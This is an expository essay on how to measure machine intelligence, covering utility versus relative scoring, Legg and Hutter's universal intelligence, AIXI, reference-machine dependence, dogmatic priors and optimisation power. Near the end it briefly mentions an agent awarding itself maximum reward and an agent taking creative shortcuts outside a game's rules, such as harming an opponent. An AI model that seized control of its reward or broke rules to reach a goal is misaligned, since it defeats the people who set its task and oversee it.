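# Measuring intelligence by utility maximisation and by competitive results in games and dialogue

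## Two ways to say that one agent is more intelligent than another

Researchers can compare the intelligence of two agents, whether people, animals or computer programs, by measuring how well each achieves its goals or by finding out which other agents each outperforms. The two methods often give the same answer. A strong chess program, for example, achieves its goal by beating its opponents. But the methods can give different answers, even in a very small bargaining problem.

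Suppose A and B are negotiating and only two deals are possible. Deal X gives A 8 units of value and B 9, while deal Y gives A 5 and B 2. If A wants as much value as possible, it should take X. If a referee scores A on beating B, A should take Y, because it then finishes three units ahead of B instead of one behind. A gets 3 fewer units under Y than under X, but B gets 7 fewer. The scoring changes which deal A should take, even though A's ability is the same in both cases.

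### Agents, goals and games

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with, including any other agents. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a general measure of machine intelligence, illustrates these terms with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing set-up is the environment, and the *reward* in each round is $1 or nothing. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one head until the coins look biased, then switch".

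With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing one earns an average of 50 cents a round, and always guessing two earns 25. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is more likely than one and becomes the better guess. A good policy for a player who does not know the bias therefore includes learning it from the tosses.

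Reward is a signal the agent receives from outside. A *utility function* is more general. It assigns a number to every outcome according to how well it serves the agent's goal. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the dollars received would prefer a certain $4 (utility 2) to a coin flip between $9 and nothing (expected utility 1.5), even though the flip pays $4.50 on average.

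A utility function can also depend on what happens to others. If A's utility is A's payoff minus B's, then A maximises utility by choosing Y. So the bargaining example doesn't contrast an agent that maximises utility with one that doesn't. Unless stated otherwise, "utility" here means the value an agent places on its own results, and *relative payoff* means its payoff minus its opponent's.

A *game*, in the technical sense, is a situation in which each agent's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, because the two players' scores always add up to 0. Other games are *general-sum*, like the bargain above, where the payoffs add up to 17 under one deal and 7 under the other. A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent,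 such as rock against someone who always plays scissors. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two drivers approaching each other are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left, because a driver who swerved right would cause a crash.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that receives a payoff of *u* leads its opponent by 2*u*, because the opponent receives −*u*. Anything that raises the agent's payoff also raises its lead, so an observer cannot tell from its choices which of the two it is trying to maximise. The same is true of any two-player game in which the payoffs add up to a fixed total.

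This has caused trouble in psychology, where researchers classify people by how they divide money or points with a stranger. In *Wherefore art thou competitors*, Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) compared two standard questionnaires using 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure has nine questions much like the choice between X and Y. A typical question offers 480 for each person, or 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. People who care only about their own total take the 540. Competitors take the last option, which gives them 60 fewer points but widens their lead from 260 to 400. The Slider Measure includes a question whose options run from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse, with the total staying at about 150. Competitors and people who care only about their own total should both pick 100 and 50.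 The Triple Dominance Measure classed 13.7% of participants as competitors and the Slider Measure only 2.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Slider questions that can't distinguish competitors from other people. These findings are about preferences rather than intelligence, but they show that some people would choose Y and that only certain situations reveal it.

### The absolute and the relative standard

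Under the *absolute standard*, one agent is more intelligent than another if it achieves its goals better across the situations under consideration. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, looked for common features, and settled on a version of this standard: the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes the idea among the main attempts to define intelligence for any kind of system.

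Legg and Hutter wanted a score that did not depend on how other agents perform, and they contrasted it with IQ. Testers scale modern IQ scores so that the average person gets 100, so a score measures someone relative to a population. If everybody improved equally, the average would still be 100. A relative score is tolerable for humans, whose differences are limited, but machines can differ by many orders of magnitude. Their population also changes with every advance in technology, so a machine's IQ could fall over a year even if the machine stayed the same.

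Under the *relative standard*, one agent is more intelligent than another if it outperforms the other, either head-to-head or against the same rivals. People ordinarily compare chess players this way, and so do chess federations, using ratings they compute from match results.

An agent's result can be relative in two senses, and either can occur without the other. Its score within a single game may be relative, as when a referee counts A's lead over B and ignores A's total. Its standing may also be relative to a *pool*, the set of opponents it happens to have met. A trading program judged only on its own profits has an absolute score, but those profits still depend on who else was in the market. The bargaining example depends on scoring by the lead, while much of the difficulty with tournaments and ratings comes from dependence on the pool.

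### Where the two standards sit among methods of evaluation

*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) sorts the tests that judge AI systems by their behaviour into three groups: human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation. In human discrimination, people assess a system by questioning or watching it, often alongside a human. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. A problem benchmark is a set of tasks that each system attempts. In peer confrontation, systems play matches against each other.

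The absolute standard fits most naturally with benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo wrote average performance as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where π is the system, M the set of problems, p(μ) the weight of problem μ, and E[R(π, μ)] the system's expected score on it. Take two problems with weights 0.7 and 0.3. A system that expects to score 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other averages 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. A steadier system with 0.6 on both averages 0.6. If the evaluator cares about the worst case instead, the steadier system wins by 0.6 to 0.4. So the absolute standard does not give a unique ranking either, until someone has chosen the problems, the weights and the way of combining scores. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, is an extreme case of the same formula, in which the problems are all computable environments and simpler ones weigh more.

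The relative standard applies to peer confrontation. Human discrimination doesn't fit either standard well, because judges may reward something other than achievement or victory. In the BotPrize, a contest held inside a shooting game, the award goes to the program that the human players find most believable as a human, so a program could win without being the best shot.

The boundary between benchmarks and matches is not sharp. Hernández-Orallo pointed out that an evaluator can treat each opponent as a problem, so that in a league of ten programs every program faces a benchmark of nine problems of the form "beat this one". *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) divides evaluation into agent-versus-task and agent-versus-agent, and likewise treats beating another agent as the task in the latter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the entries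 in an agent-versus-agent table as expected utilities, which applies the vocabulary of utility maximisation to competitive results.

If matches are rewritten as problems, the results still depend on who is in the league. Benchmark results similarly depend on the choice of tasks, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that it is easy to assemble a set that favours a particular program. Unlike fixed problems, however, opponents usually change from year to year. A score on a fixed set of puzzles keeps its meaning as long as the puzzles stay secret. To compare this year's tournament with last year's, the organisers need some players to enter both, but Hernández-Orallo warned that if they keep too many old entrants, new programs will specialise in beating them.

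Some proposals deliberately combine the two standards. The Turing Ratio, for example, rates AI systems by chess-style pairwise comparisons, but over a broad range of tasks. In their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) judged it incomplete because nobody had worked out which tasks to include or how much each should count.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and distinguishes six approaches, but has no separate group for peer confrontation. It places competitions under benchmarking and gives the example of RoboCup, a robot football tournament that Hernández-Orallo had listed under peer confrontation in 2014. Merging the two groups is harmless for most purposes, but it hides the distinction that matters here, which is that a football result depends on the other team in a way that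 an exam score does not.

### Decisions, outcomes and resources

Both standards use results as evidence of intelligence, but this evidence is imperfect because a good result can come from luck or a head start rather than a good decision.

A good decision can have a bad outcome, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" He gives you the note if you say yes and pockets it if you say no. After a dozen rounds any sensible person is saying yes. Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say yes in round 13. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the better decision, because the quality of a decision depends on what the agent could have known when making it. Expected utility captures this because it averages over all the outcomes that were possible given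 the agent's information, not just the one that followed.

The two ways of comparing agents agree more often when a game is repeated. In the coin game, with both players guessing on the same tosses of fair coins, the inferior policy of always guessing two heads beats the better one in a quarter of single rounds. Over a match of 100 rounds, it comes out ahead only about one time in a thousand. Tournaments are often too short to average out luck in this way, and Hernández-Orallo complained that the winners of some AI competitions seemed to have won mostly by luck.

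More repetition doesn't correct for unequal resources. An heir who earns 1% on $10 million makes $100,000, while a shrewd investor who doubles $1,000 makes $1,000. Ranking them by profit would mostly measure the inheritance. Evaluators can instead give every agent the same starting position or, in a game like chess where moving first is an advantage, have the players swap sides.

Computing power is a harder case, because it is unclear whether it is part of the agent or something the agent has been given. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. On that view, a program that needs a warehouse of computers to match one running on a laptop is the less intelligent of the two. Legg and Hutter disagree, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its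 brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence an agent gets from each unit of computation. That seems reasonable, provided that anyone reporting a contest between two programs also reports how much computation each one used.

### The same agents in opposite order

The two standards can rank the same agents in opposite orders even when luck plays no part and the agents start with the same resources. Suppose two programs each play A in ten separate negotiations over deals X and Y, against a B who accepts whatever A proposes. One program always proposes X and the other always proposes Y. The X program ends with 80 units and the Y program with 50, so the X program does better by the absolute standard. But the X program finishes behind B in all ten negotiations, while the Y program finishes ahead in all ten and would top a league table of wins. Someone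 hiring a negotiator would want the X program, even though the Y program would be the better entry in a tournament.

The two rankings can also disagree in a zero-sum game, for a different reason. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would easily beat a simple trial-and-error learning program at chess. Legg and Hutter nevertheless rank the learner higher, because it can pick up easy regularities in a great many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. In chess, a higher payoff always means a larger lead over the opponent, so the disagreement comes entirely from the range of environments that the evaluator counts.

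## Expected reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter rank a simple learning program above Deep Blue because it copes with more environments. To express that judgement as a number, they had to decide which environments count, how to score an agent in each one, and how much weight to give each score. Most of the problems with their measure, *universal intelligence*, come from the weights. Simpler environments get more weight, but an environment's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

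### The definition step by step

Legg and Hutter model the agent and its environment as taking turns to send signals. In cycle *k* the environment sends an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action *a*ₖ. This produces a history, *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂*a*₂ and so on. The policy π gives the probability of each possible action after any history, and the environment μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. In the coin game from the previous section, the action is the guess, the observation is the number of heads, and under μ a guess of one head earns a reward with probability 1/2. The agent's inner workings don't matter, so it could be a program, an enormous lookup table or a person pressing buttons.

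A tester can tell a person what to aim for, but has to train a dog by rewarding the right behaviour. An agent may be a program that doesn't understand language, so the tester sets its goals through rewards too. In the narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the tester can make the same agent play chess or run a maze by changing what triggers the reward.

The "wide range of environments" is every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes random environments such as a fair coin toss, because a program can calculate that heads has probability 1/2 even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the class excludes few environments that anyone has reason to care about.

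Adding up rewards raises a question about time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads from then on. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle, but any fixed rate makes the agent short-sighted beyond some horizon, and some tasks need a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own schedule, which settles how much early success matters. The value of policy π in environment μ is

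V(π, μ) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …] ≤ 1.

The coin game qualifies if its reward for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a value of 0.5.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it, and the full measure is

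Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the computable environments with bounded reward. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Any set of weights over an infinite list must eventually shrink, but Legg and Hutter also had a separate reason for favouring simple environments. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People who say 10 are applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test. To reward agents for using Occam's razor, a test has to give simple environments more weight.

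Some researchers reject this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption in the formula, that success in different environments is comparable and so can be meaningfully added together.

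### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B | Weight if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/2 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.4875. A is more intelligent by this measure, although B has the higher unweighted average (0.63 against 0.53). With the weights reversed, the same agents score 0.3375 and 0.6375, so B ranks higher.

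### How the measure orders agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real agent, but Legg and Hutter argued that they could rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even plain regularities. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is fairly complex and so carries little weight. They place a basic learner above both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and it takes the best action in the table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

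The basic learner misses some very simple patterns. Suppose an environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner's table doesn't include its own past actions. A learner whose table covers the last two cycles can find the pattern, but it fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down in the next cycle. Climbing and then sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting for two cycles, but only an agent that plans two steps ahead will choose it. Each new agent can exploit everything its predecessor could and more, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

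The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because it neglects how long learning takes. In the alternating environment the available reward halves every cycle, so about 97% of it arrives in the first five cycles, before any learner has seen much. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, raised the general problem that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good decisions in hard ones. Legg and Hutter didn't try to place humans in the order, but they thought people might score below some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

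AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It first gives each environment μ a probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), then updates these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward under these weights, though some can do better in particular environments.

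AIXI achieves the highest score almost by definition. An agent's score is its weighted average reward across all computable environments, and AIXI is the policy that maximises that average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states formally that maximal intelligence is equivalent to optimal Bayesian behaviour under the same prior.

The result therefore holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Suppose a small AIXI considers only the three environments above, and its first action determines its total reward. Going left earns 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others, while going right earns 0 in the simplest and 1 in the others. With the original weights, left is worth 0.5 and right 0.375, so AIXI goes left. With the reversed weights, left is worth 0.125 and right 0.75, so AIXI goes right. That choice maximises expected reward under the reversed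 weights but scores only 0.375 on the original measure.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine can have the same effect as reversing the weights. In a programming language with built-in list commands, for example, environments made of lists have short programs and so get large weights. This effect is limited because any universal machine can run another's programs using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes each K(μ) by at most the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter found this *invariance theorem* somewhat reassuring, though they acknowledged that the ranking of agents could still change.

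The theorem offers limited protection because a constant number of bits in the complexity becomes a constant factor in the weight. The reversal in the example requires one program to grow from 1 bit to 3 and another to shrink from 3 bits to 1, so a two-bit translator in each direction would allow it. A 100-bit translator would allow a single weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports the same exponential dependence for predictors trained with one machine's weights and tested with another's. The guarantee on their accuracy has the same form, but its constants may be very large.

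Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can make a single environment determine almost the entire score. For any environment, there is a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to begin with at least ten zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together weigh less than 0.001, so an agent's score is within 0.001 of half its value in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores near the maximum and the basic learner falls far behind, which reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking. The machine is contrived, but it satisfies their definition.

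Hibbard proved that giving every environment equal weight, which might seem to prevent anyone from rigging the weights, can make the measure useless. He considered environments with a finite number of states, none of which ever recurs, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If one environment gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the collection also contains an environment that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent visits that state at most once, so it can't find out which of the two environments it is in until it has already acted. The same holds for every state and action, so an agent can't use experience to improve its score.

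This is a version of the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation algorithms in 1997. Legg and Hutter had already answered an objection based on that theorem by pointing out that they don't weight environments equally. Their answer is fair, but it means the measure needs unequal weights to tell agents apart, and a choice of machine can distort those weights.

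Hibbard's remedy was to constrain the environments by writing them in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and with lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit stops a few tiny programs from dominating. The numerical variables tend to give similar actions similar effects, as in the physical world, so that an agent can learn from experience. He also doubted that simple environments should carry the most weight. He argued that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the environments are questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. An evaluator using a finite collection could give complex environments more weight, which would favour agent B in the example.

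Legg and Hutter would reply that complexity is different from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. This weakens Hibbard's case for weighting long programs more heavily, but it also means that Legg and Hutter's weights don't reflect how much ability an environment requires.

### Bad priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI itself perform badly. To construct their main example, the *dogmatic prior*, they take any computable policy, however poor, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives 0 reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a machine on which this environment gets, say, 99% of the initial probability and the usual mixture of environments gets 1%.

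While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI continues to assign 99% probability to the punishing environment. Departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most 0.01, because it yields no reward in the punishing environment. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI gets a third of the available reward, while random guessing would get half.

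This problem is less severe for ordinary prediction. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can learn from its mistakes and correct a bad starting point. Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of errors. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a dogmatic AIXI that expects harm from other actions never tries them and never learns that the harm would not occur.

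It follows that, whichever reference machine the measure uses, an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to favour it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting the environments, but it can't serve as an objective standard of intelligence because every policy meets it. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this holds for all policies, including AIXI. If two policies choose differently at some point, then for each choice there is an environment that gives reward 1 forever after that choice and 0 forever after the other, so neither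 policy can do at least as well everywhere.

### Replies to the problem of the reference machine

Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine in good faith, and the most common reply is to allow only natural machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists.

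One could also require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This may not exclude even the dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running the ordinary machine on a dogmatic one with a threshold of 0.01 takes only seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction must describe the favoured policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

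*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes choosing the machine by convention. If everyone agreed on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it, the constants in the paper's prediction results would be small and the exact choice would matter little. This would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the agreed machine was the right one.

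Averaging over all universal machines doesn't single one out either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that a mixture over all of them gives the same class of priors as single machines do. Any solution based on natural machines must therefore restrict the weight each machine may get.

Other researchers have tried to fix the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration can reduce AIXI's failures. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and acts on it for a while. But an agent that tries everything will sometimes do things it expects to be disastrous. Exploration also doesn't change the measure, since the evaluator still has to choose the weights.

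Genewein and colleagues make the largest concession. They use the score to formally ground terms such as "superintelligence", and say that they don't intend it literally. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a general predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. They also consider restricting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, though AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict restriction. Choosing tasks that interest humans is a sensible way to build a useful test, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure free of any particular culture or species.

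### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed machine, no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no algorithm can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition of intelligence need not be a test of it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. In practice they can check for only some regularities, so a sequence could pass every check and still have a hidden pattern. They keep the definition and look for better checks.

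*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a practical version called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It uses BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for producing random values. The software writes programs at random and treats each one as an environment, which reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. The method doesn't need to calculate an environment's complexity, because shorter programs turn up more often by chance and so get more weight. The software discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. It also runs each program a second time with the rewards negated, so an agent acting at random averages zero.

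Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which ignores everything.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations.
- Q(0), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ), a refinement that passes credit back to earlier actions.
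- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs every learner scored lower. MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the others stayed in the same order. How a powerful agent ranks against a simple one therefore depends on how much time the evaluator allows, which is the gap in Legg and Hutter's argument about simple learners.

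The results barely changed when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of observation and reward. These were small changes to a single machine, BF, which they described as only one data point. It is encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results, but those results don't show how a very different machine would behave. The environments are also odd. Programs shorter than five symbols were dull, and many of those around 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

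An easier approach is to replace the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, as *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does in studying energy efficiency. The score is then computable and has the same form as the three-environment example, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, addresses both the incomputability and the choice of machine. His test uses *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the total is 30 bits. This quantity is computable because a search can stop running programs that take too long. His reference machine is a small language model, and the programs are hints in plain English. For the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a hint might be "Mediterranean countries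 clockwise from Italy". A question's difficulty is the lowest total among the hints found that get the model to continue the sequence correctly, including the time the model takes. Words that are more predictable to the model add less to the total.

His software generated 151 sequences, of which 51 passed all the checks when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Twelve language models attempted those 51. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A fairly weak reference machine can therefore rate the difficulty of questions for much stronger models. Its ratings are also closer to what people mean by difficulty than Legg and Hutter's weights are, because they measure the work needed to find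 the solution.

The choice of reference machine still mattered. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, only 32 sequences passed, and their difficulties were generally higher. Hernández-Orallo accepts a bias towards English and Western culture in exchange for a machine that shares human background knowledge. The test also consists entirely of sequences, so the models never act and see what happens. It therefore leaves out exploration, the source of AIXI's problems with bad priors.

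### Agents that don't pursue the reward

Universal intelligence measures only how well an agent collects the reward its environment supplies. An agent could plan brilliantly towards some other goal, ignore the reward, and score no better than one acting at random. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent using AIXI's methods to minimise its reward gets the lowest score of all, and that scoring so low is as hard as scoring high, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. It would be odd to call such an agent less intelligent than a random one.

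Legg and Hutter used rewards because an evaluator needs a way to set a task for an agent that may not understand instructions, and because an agent that never pursues anything has no observable intelligence. They admitted that this method mixes up the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to do it. They also granted that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent couldn't control the reward, because it could then award itself the maximum. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment.

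Work on AIXI has since extended the theory of an ideal agent beyond supplied rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the agent to any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy exists. Measuring intelligence without a supplied reward is harder, because the evaluator has to know which utility function to score an unfamiliar agent by. Vanessa Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence addresses this by measuring how well an agent's policy serves a goal that the evaluator attributes to it.

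## The strength of a decision algorithm

An evaluator could let each agent keep its own goal and measure how much utility it achieves on average, but the units of utility are arbitrary. The person in the first section whose utility is the square root of the dollars received assigns a utility of 2 to a guaranteed $4, and an expected utility of 1.5 to a coin flip between $9 and nothing. If we multiply all this person's utilities by 5 and add 3, these become 13 and 10.5. The person would still make the same choice in every gamble, so both sets of numbers describe the same goal. We therefore can't tell from an average of 13 on this goal whether the person is more intelligent than an agent that averages 2 on some other goal. Legg and Hutter avoided the problem by giving every agent the same goal, reward, on a fixed scale.

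If each goal is rescaled so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, an agent's score can depend on outcomes that no agent would bring about. For example, if the possible outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10, an agent that gets 5 scores 0.5. If the goal also has an outcome worth −990 that no agent would bring about, the same agent scores 0.995 for the same result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals, found a similar weakness in a more elaborate formula that also measures utility from the worst outcome.

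### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that uses only the order of the outcomes. The evaluator needs to know which outcomes the agent prefers to which, and how likely each outcome would be if nothing were steering towards it. *Optimisation power* is then

OP = log₂(1 / P),

where P is the probability that chance alone would produce an outcome at least as preferred as the one the agent got. An agent that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. The standard example, which *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes, is a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match it. That is worth log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits.

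Stretching or shifting the utilities doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the score. This means agents with unrelated goals can be scored in the same unit. Opening a lock that has 1,000 possible combinations scores about 10 bits, and putting 13 shuffled cards in order scores 32.5. Each extra bit halves the set of outcomes that would have been good enough, so moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds as much to the score as moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

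A burglar who guesses the combination at the first attempt also scores 10 bits. To separate skill from luck, Yudkowsky suggested scoring the plan instead of the outcome, if the evaluator knows the agent's utility function and the likely consequences of each plan. The score then measures how rare it is for a plan to have such a high expected utility. An evaluator who knows only how the agent ranks the outcomes can average the bits over everything that might happen, but this average can favour the wrong plan. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A plan that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A plan that gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 the other half. Its average of 0.79 bits is higher, although its expected utility is only 2 and the agent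 would prefer the first plan.

This example comes from *Optimisation Measures* (2023), which looked for a formula without such faults. The score should change smoothly, and multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them shouldn't change it. It should be zero when the agent leaves expected utility unchanged, and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of a gamble between two results should be the average of their scores. The essay proved that any formula meeting these requirements is just expected utility on a rescaled version of the original scale. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to derive a new quantity from utility functions, as Claude Shannon derived information from probabilities.

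Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the requirement about averages. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. It ranks the two plans correctly, and the coin flip scores below zero because its expected utility is lower than the 2.33 from doing nothing.

### Yudkowsky's criteria and the creative shortcut

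In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky wanted a definition that describes what intelligence does rather than what an intelligent thing looks like. He thought the Turing test failed to do this, much as it would be useless to tell aircraft designers that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly. The definition should also yield a quantity that isn't specific to humans. As an illustration, he imagined the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane to do well on a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. An evaluator should also be able to compare agents with different utility functions, and to work out an agent's goal by watching it.

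He also argued that measuring how well an agent plays chess isn't enough, because in real life it isn't an illegal move to pluck the opponent's queen off the board or shoot the opponent. A chess score can't measure an agent's ability to find such creative shortcuts.

This objection applies to any contest with fixed rules, and to most benchmarks. Organisers have good reasons to forbid shortcuts, since a chess tournament that let players threaten their opponents would partly measure something other than skill at chess. But a result obtained under the rules only measures how well a player searches among the permitted moves, not whether the player would notice a much better move in a situation without a referee.

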